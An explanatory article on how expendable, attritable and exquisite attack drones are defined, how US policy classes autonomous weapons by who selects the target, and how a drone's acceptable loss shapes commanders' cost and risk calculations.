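# Expendable, Attritable and Exquisite Attack Drones: How the Classes Differ and What That Means for Human Control

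## Where humans decide in a drone attack

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or is itself a weapon. Some attack drones fire missiles or drop bombs and then fly home. A one-way attack drone has a built-in warhead and destroys itself on its target; if it can wait over an area first, militaries also call it a loitering munition. Planners class all of these aircraft as expendable, attritable or exquisite, depending on how readily they accept losing them. These classes reflect cost and scarcity, not how much of an attack the machine carries out without a person. For example, a pilot may steer a cheap drone until impact, and an expensive one may fly for hours with nobody at the controls.

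A drone attack is a chain of smaller tasks, which people and software divide in many different ways. Debates about human control often treat it as a single act performed by either a human or a machine.

### The steps of an attack

US military doctrine breaks an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list began as a slogan. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" joined the phrase later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Soldiers usually call the whole sequence the kill chain. A person or a machine can act at every step:

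1. Find. A soldier spots a vehicle on a video feed, or a receiver picks up a radar signal.
2. Fix. An analyst or an image-recognition program establishes where the object is and what it is.
3. Track. A camera operator or a tracking program keeps hold of the object as it moves.
4. Target. A commander, an operator or a program selects this object for attack. Here, too, people match a weapon to the target and check the choice against the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire.
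5. Engage. A pilot steers the drone into the target or releases a missile, or onboard guidance takes over for the last stretch.
6. Assess. Someone finds out what the strike did. A one-way drone no longer exists by then, so another drone, a satellite or an observer has to look.

The fourth step matters most for human control because it is where a possible target becomes an actual one. But the earlier steps limit how much control a decision at that step provides. If software labels a tractor as a tank and an officer approves the strike because of that label, a human has chosen the target, but based on bad information.

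The choice can also come long before the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, normally 72 to 96 hours ahead. Once the joint force commander has approved those missions, the air component commander delegates the authority to engage to the operators who carry them out. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during the day's operations, and staff may have to complete the whole process in minutes. According to the doctrine, the steps are the same in substance and only the timing differs. A human may therefore have selected a drone's target three days before the drone reaches it, or a few seconds before.

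### Flying and choosing

Flight autonomy is the ability to fly and navigate without a human steering, and targeting autonomy is the ability to select and attack a target without a further human decision. People, including officials, often confuse the two because both are called "autonomy". Gregory Allen gives an example in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Pentagon official wanted future hypersonic weapons to use autonomy to improve how they fly. This concerns guidance and navigation, though it sounds alarming to anyone worried about killer robots. US policy on autonomous weapons applies only to selecting and engaging targets.

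Small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the onboard camera, have very little autonomy in either flying or choosing targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission, in which it takes three to six people to hit one target with one drone. A pilot flies the drone, another operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, and an engineer prepares the payload. A commander, rather than the pilot, decides whether to engage.

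The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, can do much more on their own. They don't need anyone to steer them, and they can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another through Anduril's Lattice software, so one person can command a team of them. When an Altius identifies a possible target, the operator still decides whether to attack or abort. This account comes from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cited in July 2026.

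In its autonomous mode, the Israeli Harpy attacks without a person choosing the specific target or approving the attack. It circles over a region for up to nine hours, listening for radio emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source of a match and destroys it. People still shape the result by compiling the library, picking the region and deciding when to launch. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and Allen notes that its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, openly calls it an autonomous weapon.

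A human can still have chosen the target even when each aircraft doesn't have its own ground operator. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch to something a person has already identified, and drones can work the same way. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while software on board could adjust a drone's flight path even after it lost its radio link to the pilot. In other arrangements, the person who decides may sit in the cockpit of a nearby fighter.

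An operator with a working link and a live picture may only be watching while the weapon selects targets, ready to stop it if something looks wrong. Counting operators is therefore a poor guide to whether a person chose the target.

### The categories in US policy

The definitions used most often in this debate come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update it. The 2023 text sorts weapons by the operator's role in targeting. Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the cycle of decisions that leads to the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the two vocabularies as follows.

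| Category in the directive | What defines it | Loop label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | After activation, it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected | In the loop | A fire-and-forget missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | It can select and engage targets without further input, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop | The Altius, as Anduril has marketed it |
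| Autonomous weapon system | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Out of the loop | The Harpy in autonomous mode |

The match is only rough, because the directive treats an operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon rather than as a separate category between the others. The supervisor can stop an attack without having chosen the target.

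The semi-autonomous category is also much broader than its name suggests. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final phase. A machine may therefore handle nearly every step of the kill chain except selecting the target. The category also includes homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, crews rely on tactics to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the operator's selected targets in view when it switches on. Whether the munition hits a target the operator chose then depends partly on aim and timing, and on the target still being where the crew expected.

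The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a model of tank. An officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model within a given area has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a drone that can carry out that order by itself is an autonomous weapon. The Harpy is also an autonomous weapon because its library holds types of radar.

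The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser- and wire-guided weapons as examples. This exclusion plausibly covers first-person-view drones that a pilot flies into the target. If so, the most closely controlled drones fall outside the directive's three categories.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces one widely used definition of human-in-the-loop weapons to Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, which in 2012 described them as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". Under that wording the robot can select the target if a human gives the order, whereas under the directive's wording the operator selects it. An Altius that proposes a target and waits for approval fits both, because approving a proposal formally counts as selecting a target. The label is the same whether the operator studies the image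 for a minute or taps a button in half a second.

"In the loop" can also wrongly suggest that a person stays involved throughout an attack. A fire-and-forget missile counts as in the loop because a person selected the target before launch, even if nobody can call the missile back. A supervisor who can halt an operator-supervised weapon mid-attack has more contact with it, even though its label implies looser human control.

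The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive. Allen quotes an army colonel working on counter-drone systems who said in 2021 that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement, and a four-star general who said the same about lethal force against people. Allen writes of the colonel, "He is simply wrong." In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) was still correcting Pentagon officials and world leaders who cited this nonexistent requirement. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive while it was being revised, so this is about as authoritative a reading as an outsider can get.

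The directive does require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. An autonomous weapon can meet that standard, at least in theory. Many of the directive's critics want the stronger standard of meaningful human control.

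### Why the labels are disputed

Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" also describes how sophisticated a machine is. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Definitions Risk to Success in Fielding Autonomous Aircraft* that there are almost as many definitions as people working in the field. Penney defines automated systems by their fixed programming and autonomous ones by machine learning, which lets them adapt to conditions their designers did not script. That distinction is useful for engineers building aircraft that are meant to return, but Penney does not apply it to loitering munitions. If someone did, the Harpy, which is autonomous under the directive, would probably count as automated, because matching a signal against a library takes no machine learning.

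A weapon's category depends on what it is permitted to do as well as what it is capable of doing. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security argues that certain systems could now operate fully autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its main example is the Altius, which can reportedly run an entire mission by itself. Anduril has advertised the drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in the field the operator has reportedly been "in" the loop. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from the manufacturer, but the general point seems right. A new order, or perhaps a changed software setting, could move such a drone from one category to another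 without altering anything visible from outside.

The dispute over the Kargu-2 shows how hard this makes it to establish the facts. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of this Turkish drone in Libya against logistics convoys and retreating fighters, without any data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. As with Spiderweb, the missing data link cannot settle the question, because a person may have selected the target before the link was lost. A specification sheet cannot settle it either, because it shows at best what the drone was able to do.

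The boundary of a "specific target group" can be unclear even when everyone agrees on the facts. An example in Just Security has a brigade send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. At that point, an officer has clearly selected the target. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, software is deciding which tanks count as part of the group, and the officer's original choice determines less and less of what is attacked. The directive does not specify how tightly bound the group must be.

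Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, object instead that everyone is looking at the drone and not at the software that commands it. Software that commands many drones at once can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike, and they expect it to do so soon without a human operator in the loop. A drone that receives its target from such software might have only flight autonomy, so an inspector who examined the drone alone would miss that no human had chosen the target. Bondar and Mande would therefore count the commanding software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. They also say the directive should cover any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and might include programs that only pass information to a person who then decides. DiNapoli reaches a related conclusion about vocabulary, arguing that the loop was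 a helpful picture for simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex.

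## How expendable, attritable and exquisite drones are defined

Unlike the categories in Directive 3000.09, the three loss-based classes take account of what a drone costs and whether it comes back. An expendable drone is designed for a single use, so its owner expects to lose it. An attritable drone can come back and fly again, but it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some. An exquisite drone is so capable, costly and scarce that its owner considers a loss unacceptable. Most officials would probably accept these definitions in outline, but they agree much less about the prices and about which aircraft belong in which class.

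### From the Predator to a three-way scheme

"Attritable" comes from attrition, the gradual loss of a force in combat. Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024), in *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, quote research that traces the word's first official use to a 1999 Pentagon report on the Predator, then a surveillance drone. The report, *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. It calls the system attritable and adds in parentheses that each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million. It also notes that losing one over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology, so cost was not the only reason to tolerate a loss.

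The $3.5 million covered the aircraft alone. A complete Predator system had four aircraft, a ground control station and satellite equipment, and DOT&E listed an average unit cost of $61.9 million. If one aircraft crashed, most of what the military had paid for was still intact. The Air Force also expected crashes. A 1998 contract included 11 "attrition" aircraft in addition to the regular sets of four.

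In the same sentence, the report says that the Predator "can operate autonomously", although it later lists autonomous flight among the functions that needed more work. Attritability and autonomy have often been mentioned together since then, which may be why people assume they go together. But the Predator was attritable because it was cheap and held few secrets, regardless of how well it could fly itself.

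About two decades later, the US Air Force began using "attritable" for a class of aircraft. According to the Mitchell Institute (2020), the service had traditionally bought two kinds of capability. Expendable systems, such as cruise missiles, must destroy themselves to have an effect. Exquisite ones, such as fighters, bombers and surveillance aircraft, must serve for 30 years or more. Attritable aircraft would fall between the two. Their engines and structures need to last only a few years, or even months, so the Air Force could skip much of the maintenance that long-lived aircraft require. The institute compares them to disposable lighters, which work as well as expensive ones and are thrown away when the fuel runs out.

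In the Air Force's scheme, as Milonas and colleagues describe it, an expendable system flies once and is certain to be lost. An attritable one flies between 1 and 100 times and costs $2 million to $20 million. The top class, called "sophisticated", flies many times, costs a lot and has a very low loss tolerance. The lower limit of one flight is odd, because it would let a single-use aircraft count as attritable. *Understanding the Promise of Skyborg and Low-Cost Attritable UAVs* (Gunzinger and Autenried, 2021), the briefing behind that account, gives "tens to 100 sorties" for a reusable aircraft, which fits the idea of an attritable system better.

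The price range is so wide mainly because the aircraft carry different equipment. The Mitchell Institute estimates that the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone made by the American company Kratos, would cost $2 million to $3 million with minimal equipment. With more sensors, electronics and other mission systems, the price rises to between $10 million and $20 million. (An F-16 fighter costs about $70 million.) Most of a fully equipped Valkyrie's value is in equipment that ground crews can swap between flights, so a commander may be more willing to risk the same airframe on one flight than on the next.

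### The House tries to fix the prices

In 2023, the House Armed Services Committee tried to write the three classes into law. The target was the collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, a large jet-powered drone that the Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* lists air-to-air combat, ground attack and electronic warfare among its possible missions. Section 218 of the House's defence bill for fiscal 2024 would have made the Air Force and Navy sort these aircraft by class and keep each class under a price cap. Defense One's *Air Force bristles at congressional cost limits for robot wingmen* (2023) gives the terms:

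- An expendable CCA is one that the military intends to lose after its mission. Cap: $3 million.
- An attritable CCA flies multiple missions but may not return. Cap: $10 million.
- An exquisite CCA flies multiple missions, and its loss is not acceptable. Cap: $25 million.

Representative Rob Wittman, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, wanted to stop a familiar pattern in which the Pentagon started a programme meant to be affordable, kept adding requirements, and ended up buying fewer aircraft than planned.

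Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, was "very opposed" and claimed not to know where the categories had come from. Wittman told Defense One that the Air Force had come up with them and later dropped them, and that the committee had discussed the cost targets with the service. Wittman seems to be right about the categories, since the Mitchell Institute based its diagram of the three options on a graphic from a May 2020 Air Force briefing. It is less clear that he is right about the cost targets, because the Air Force's ceiling for an attritable aircraft had been $20 million, twice the House's.

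The Air Force said it objected because the programme was at an early stage and it did not want to limit it before companies had shown what they could build. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force ‘Very Opposed’ to Lawmakers’ Proposed Cost Limits for CCAs* reports that Kendall wanted an open competition in which firms would demonstrate capabilities and argue that they were worth the cost. The service also planned to buy CCAs in two increments, or successive generations, which do not indicate how willing it would be to lose an aircraft. The first would put affordable aircraft into service quickly, and the second would add capabilities once crews had learned how to use them.

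Price was probably a reason as well. Kendall had been talking about a unit cost of $20 million, according to Defense Daily's *HASC CCA Proposal Would Require Significant Unit Cost Drop*. Section 218 would have classed an aircraft at that price as exquisite. To buy it, the Air Force would have had to declare its loss unacceptable, even though the aircraft's appeal was that commanders could accept losing some.

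House and Senate negotiators removed the proposed cost caps and accepted the Air Force's plan for increments in section 224 of their report, according to Defense Daily's *Authorization Conferees Remove HASC-Proposed CCA Cost Caps*. The War Zone's *Loyal Wingman Drone Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Defense Bill* reports that they instead required twice-yearly data on design and testing milestones and on costs from engines to spare parts, along with target prices for each aircraft. The negotiators also told both services to explain by May 2024 how they defined affordability for drones on "either attritable or expendable mission taskings". That wording applies the terms to missions, so the same aircraft could fall into either class.

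By November 2023 the estimates had risen, and Kendall put the price of the first CCAs at between a quarter and a third of an F-35's, or $20.5 million to $27.5 million by The War Zone's calculation. The low end is above the Air Force's old ceiling for attritable aircraft, and the high end is above the House's proposed cap for exquisite ones. Yet Kendall still said the service could lose a fraction of them without much operational effect. Air Force officials had begun to say "affordable mass" instead of "attritable", but Shephard Media's *USAF plans major CCA expansion with new suppliers and billions in funding*, from 2026, still describes the planned family of aircraft as attritable.

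### Other ways to sort drones

The Royal Air Force avoids fixed prices. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, from March 2024, divides its future drones into three tiers:

- Tier 1, disposable: the drone lasts for one mission or very few.
- Tier 2, attritable: commanders expect the drone to survive the mission but can accept losses.
- Tier 3, survivable: the drone is of high or strategic value, and losing it would significantly affect how the RAF fights.

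The strategy's glossary cross-refers "disposable" to "expendable" and "survivable" to "exquisite", so the tiers correspond fairly closely to the American classes. The tiers differ in value to defence, which the Royal Air Force describes as part financial cost and part exploitation cost. Exploitation cost presumably means what an enemy could gain from the wreckage, which also worried DOT&E about the Predator. An aircraft that is cheap to build but full of secret electronics could therefore be placed in a high tier.

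"Survivable" is a misleading name for the top tier, because the military normally uses the word for aircraft that are hard to shoot down, and not all top-tier drones are. The Royal Air Force warns that its large remotely piloted aircraft, the Reaper and its successor Protector, are more vulnerable in a war against a well-armed state.

The RAF strategy is also unusually clear about autonomy, which its glossary defines separately from the tiers. With "conditional autonomy", a human selects the actions and the system carries them out under supervision. A "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions in conditions a human has specified, and a "fully autonomous" one does so in all conditions without supervision. The strategy does not tie any of these levels to a tier. The RAF wants the whole fleet to carry out tasks without continuous human control and to recognise targets automatically.

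The terms vary even within one government. A month before the RAF published its tiers, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Drone Strategy* described the same family of aircraft simply as "expendable". The first of them, StormShroud, entered service in May 2025, according to *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025), a notice from DE&S, the ministry's procurement agency.

The Pentagon formally sorts drones into five groups by maximum take-off weight, operating altitude and speed, with no criterion for how acceptable it is to lose one. The Congressional Research Service traces the scheme to 2007 and 2008 and says it was partly meant to fit military drones into civilian airspace. The upper limit of Group 2, for instance, is 55 pounds because American aviation rules use that weight to define a small drone. Group 3 covers drones from there to 1,320 pounds, and Groups 4 and 5 are heavier.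 Critics say that Group 3 is too broad and that the groups don't indicate how automated a drone is. The groups don't indicate price or service life either, so a Group 3 drone could be a one-way weapon or a reusable scout.

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a proposal from a military think tank that advises NATO, also defines a class of aircraft, but by the autonomy they provide rather than by their airframes. It then recommends "attritable" variants to build up numbers, and uses "exquisite" for the expensive crewed aircraft that NATO already relies on. This order seems sensible, since planners establish what the machine can do without a person before they decide how many they can accept losing.

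### Where the classes blur

Commanders can send a reusable aircraft on a one-way mission. The Mitchell Institute describes an Air Force research programme to build drones that crews could expend or recover as the mission required. Aviation Week's *USAF Defines Price Range For 'Attritable' UAS* calls such aircraft either reusable surveillance platforms or "hybrid cruise missiles". The US Army describes its Launched Effects, small drones that cost about $501,000 each, as "attritable or optionally recoverable". Operators can also recover and reuse some one-way attack drones in certain circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it may be worth doing so when a loitering munition finds no target.

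It is hard to say what separates a cruise missile from a drone that can be used as one. NATO's definition of an unmanned aircraft excludes cruise missiles. Schmidt and Haider (2021), in *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles*, keep that exclusion in their own proposed definition but concede that the line between ordnance and aircraft is no longer useful. They point to improved accuracy. Half of the V-1 flying bombs Germany launched in the Second World War would miss by more than 10 kilometres, while for a modern cruise missile that distance is 10 metres or less. They reason that with such precision and cheap production, it can make more sense to crash an aircraft into its target than to build one that drops a bomb and returns. The distinction matters less for human control, because the Pentagon's directive applies the same test of who selects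 the target to both drones and missiles.

Affordability also depends on the buyer's budget. In 2023 the US Air Force had budgeted $5.8 billion over five years for CCAs alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence planned to spend £4.6 billion over ten years on uncrewed systems of every kind. Losing one $20 million aircraft would use up just under 2 percent of the American programme's average annual budget, more than 3 percent of Britain's for all uncrewed systems, and a fifth of the budget of a country that spent $100 million a year. Fleet size also matters. The Air Force hopes to have more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to GovCon Wire's *Why the Air Force Wants $1B in FY27 for This UAS Program*. A country with a dozen would probably treat each one as exquisite, even if it was marketed as attritable.

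Dean argues in *Attritable Aircraft* that whether a loss is acceptable depends mainly on which side gains more from the exchange. Losing a highly sophisticated drone may be acceptable if it destroys an air-defence site that was holding back an entire strike force, but would be a waste on a routine patrol. On this view, price alone does not determine which aircraft are attritable, although Dean also says that an attritable aircraft must cost considerably less than a crewed one and exist in sufficient numbers.

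In its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee said the Pentagon's definition of attritable drones "remains ambiguous", according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee ordered a briefing on how each service defines "attritable" in dollars per aircraft for all five groups of drones.

The complaint was fair. Milonas and colleagues cite a price range of $2 million to $20 million as the Pentagon's definition of "attritable", then say that the Skydio RQ-28A, an Army scouting drone that starts at around $39,800, meets it. The top of that range is about 500 times the drone's starting price. The Pentagon also chose the Switchblade 600, a one-way drone, for its Replicator initiative, which was supposed to supply "attritable" systems.

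Usage was still inconsistent in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee used "low-cost and attritable" in a section heading of its new bill to describe drones in Groups 4 and 5, the heaviest groups. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, use "attritable" for systems that cost orders of magnitude less than today's purpose-built military platforms. That definition seems to exclude a $20 million CCA.

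### Class and target selection

The table compares eight systems. Some class labels are judgments, because manufacturers and governments do not always assign a class. The Reaper, for example, is labeled exquisite because the Mitchell Institute puts long-lived surveillance aircraft in that class. A dash means there is no sourced price, and most of the other figures are estimates several years old.

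| System | Class | Latest sourced price | Reuse | Who or what selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | Expendable | – | None | A commander decides, and a pilot steers the drone to impact |
| Switchblade 600 | Expendable, though part of an "attritable" initiative | About $100,000 in 2024, per Milonas and colleagues | None in normal use | An operator, who can break off an attack and resume it |
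| Altius 600 and 700 | Expendable when used as a munition | – | None after an attack | Software proposes a target, and an operator approves or aborts |
| Harpy | Expendable | – | None after an attack | In autonomous mode, software that matches radar signals to a library |
| XQ-58A Valkyrie | Attritable | $2–3 million bare or $10–20 million equipped in 2020, per the Mitchell Institute | Limited number of flights | In Air Force plans, the crew of a crewed aircraft, who order weapons release |
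| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | Attritable | $2–3 million in 2021, an unofficial estimate in Dean | Multiple flights | In the same plans, the crew of a crewed aircraft |
| First CCAs | Attritable by description, exquisite by the House's price caps | $20.5–27.5 million in 2023, per The War Zone | Multiple flights | Software that takes direction from human pilots |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Exquisite | – | Many flights | A crew on the ground |

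The expendable rows alone cover almost the whole range of human involvement, from the first-person-view drone to the Harpy. Knowing that a drone is expendable is therefore not enough to determine how humans are involved in its use.

Attritable aircraft tend to be autonomous, which is why people often assume that attritable means autonomous. Dean calls highly advanced AI a prerequisite for attritable aircraft, and the Mitchell Institute contrasts them with the Reaper, whose crew needs a secure link to control it. Because jamming could cut such links deep in enemy territory, the Air Force intended attritable aircraft to react to threats on their own, with a human monitoring them and stepping in when necessary. But the risk of losing the link depends on where the aircraft flies and how good the enemy's jammers are, so a $100 million drone in the same airspace would lose its link just as easily.

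Much of the planned autonomy also concerns flying. Dean describes an arrangement in which software handles the manoeuvres and people order the weapons release. New software or a new policy could change that division, as with the Altius. The Mitchell Institute quotes General Mike Holmes, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, who expected the service to give attritable aircraft goals and prioritised targets, then teach them to "make more decisions" on their own.

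Conversely, Section 218's cost caps could have changed a drone's class without changing how people control it. A CCA at $9 million could have counted as attritable, but at $24 million it would have had to be classed as exquisite, even with the same software and the same pilot giving it orders.

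## How the acceptable loss of a drone changes its use

A drone's class strongly affects how commanders use it, but is a poor guide to who selects its targets. Commanders who can accept losing a drone can send it into defended airspace, use it against minor targets and launch many more like it.

### When a sortie pays

A simple rule shows how price changes the decision. It is only an illustration, and real commanders weigh much more. A sortie, meaning one flight by one aircraft, pays if

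sV > qC + m

Here s is the chance that the sortie succeeds, V is the value of destroying the target, q is the chance of losing the aircraft, C is its price, and m covers other costs such as fuel and weapons. Both accidents and enemy fire count towards q. Some of the Reapers that the United States lost in its 2026 war with Iran crashed after their communications links failed, according to an official cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

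Suppose the target is worth $2 million, the sortie has a 50 percent chance of success and the costs other than the risk to the aircraft come to $50,000. The expected gain is $1 million, or $950,000 after those costs. Dividing $950,000 by the aircraft's price gives the highest chance of loss at which the sortie is still worth flying. The table uses the three price caps that the House committee proposed in 2023. Its last column lists the minimum target value that would justify the flight if the chance of loss were 10 percent.

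| Price of the aircraft | Highest acceptable chance of loss, for a $2 million target | Lowest target value that justifies a 10 percent chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 3.8% | $5.1 million |
| $10 million | 9.5% | $2.1 million |
| $3 million | 32% | $0.7 million |

A $100,000 drone is worth sending even if it is certain to be lost. The sortie then costs $150,000 in total, against an expected gain of $1 million. The sortie would still be worth its cost if the chance of success were only 8 percent, so a commander could rationally launch drones that fail more than nine times out of ten.

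Designing a drone for a single use has this effect only if the drone is also cheap. A one-way drone costing $3 million, the House's cap for expendable aircraft, would need a target worth $6.1 million to justify an attack with a 50% chance of success.

The Pentagon now openly reasons in these terms. In a November 2026 memo, it included "winning the cost exchange" in the mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the US military's scattered drone efforts (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

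### What the rule leaves out

Losing a drone can cost its owner more than the purchase price. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the Reaper had no active production line and that the Pentagon and Congress had no funded plan to replace it. An owner who cannot replace a lost aircraft also loses every later mission it would have flown. If the lost missions double the cost of losing a $25 million aircraft, the highest acceptable chance of loss in the example falls from 3.8 to 1.9 percent.

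The rule also counts every failure as a sortie that gained nothing, whether the drone crashes in an empty field or hits a bus. Including civilian harm would require adding a term to the cost side, equal to the chance of an unintended engagement multiplied by the harm it would do. That term does not shrink when the aircraft gets cheaper. Putting a dollar figure on it would be artificial, because the law of armed conflict requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, regardless of the aircraft's price.

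A drone's price also leaves out the harm from lost secrets and from the retaliation that a shootdown may start. Both can be much worse than losing the airframe. The harm depends on what the drone carries and where it flies, so a commander who looked only at the price could easily send a cheap drone on a mission that wasn't worth the risk.

### How large numbers multiply rare errors

For the price of one $25 million aircraft, a military could buy 250 drones at $100,000 each. Attacks on that scale are plausible. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) describes American plans to clear a path for armoured forces with mass drone strikes.

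Suppose that each of the 250 drones carries out one strike, and that each strike independently has a 1 percent chance of being an unintended engagement. The 1 percent is an assumption, not a measured rate. The expected number of unintended engagements is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. The chance of having none is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 92 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent for the whole attack would require an error rate of about 1 in 25,000 per strike.

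The risk of an unintended engagement grows with the number of attacks, regardless of how many aircraft carry them out. If a reusable aircraft carries four weapons, each with the same 1 percent error rate, one flight has about a 4 percent chance of an unintended engagement. Over 63 flights it would release 252 weapons, and its expected number of errors would be practically the same as that of the 250 drones, so comparing the drones with a single flight would be unfair. Many cheap drones also never get to attack. If air defences and jamming stopped half of the 250, the expected number of errors would fall to 1.25 and the chance of at least one to about 72 percent.

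The reusable aircraft leaves more time to notice a mistake. At one flight a day, it would need about two months to release its 252 weapons, so investigators could look into the first bad strike before most of the other strikes took place. If 250 drones attack within an hour, nobody has time to do that. A commander could regain some of that time by launching the drones in batches.

Drones that run the same software probably don't make errors independently. If they shared a fault and the overall error rate stayed the same, the average would still be 2.5 errors per attack, but many attacks would produce none and a few would produce a great many.

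### Does a high price hold commanders back?

Some of the worry about cheap drones rests on the idea that expense has been an unplanned check on the use of force. An officer who risks a $25 million aircraft has to be able to justify it, and a small fleet can only fly so many missions. On this view, cheap drones remove that check, and no regulation replaces it. *Looking back to look forward*, a study of autonomous systems in the light of past conflicts, supports part of this view. It argues that their most revolutionary effect is to make military force less expensive and less politically risky. The savings help a military build up numbers and firepower, and the lower political risk makes it easier to use force without escalation or a loss of support at home.

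Most writers who make this kind of argument are thinking of casualties, though, not the price of aircraft. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh quotes Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, as saying that uncrewed systems let politicians avoid the consequences of sending condolence letters. That applies to both a $100,000 drone and a $130 million one.

The war with Iran is evidence against the idea that a drone's price restrains commanders. By 9 March 2026, less than two weeks after the war began, the United States had already lost 11 Reapers, according to a CBS News report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. Commanders kept sending them, and by August the total had reached at least 45, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). That was about a quarter of the fleet by the count in ynet Global's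 *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026).

The Air Force was using an exquisite drone much as its planners had said they would use attritable aircraft, probably because the alternative was a crewed fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Reapers with helping to keep crewed American fighters from being shot down over hostile territory during that early period. The decision rule does not account for this because it compares flying the drone only with keeping it at home, and not with sending another aircraft.

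The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that shortages of weapons, including Reapers, had constrained President Trump's military options. The Pentagon responded by looking for aircraft it could lose more easily. In July, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, called the reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable". It asked companies for cheaper drones, though it expected to lose many of them, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). If price does limit how militaries use drones, they try to remove that limit as soon as they feel it. Price may still have restrained some individual missions, since loss figures don't include flights that commanders decided against.

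Cheaper drones can make commanders more careful. Watching a suspected target for another hour exposes the drone to more danger. If that hour adds two percentage points to the chance of loss, the expected cost is $500,000 for a $25 million drone but only $60,000 for a $3 million one. A commander with the cheaper drone can therefore more easily justify waiting until civilians have left, or until the picture is clear enough to tell a rocket launcher from a lorry. Neither drone carries a pilot whose safety might justify a hasty shot.

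A downed drone also has no crew to rescue, so no one mounts a rescue operation that can lead to the loss of more aircraft. After Iran brought down an American F-15E fighter in April 2026, US forces deliberately destroyed two MC-130J transport aircraft that had been supporting the search for its crew. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also destroyed four of their own light helicopters during rescue operations.

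I find neither side's case complete.

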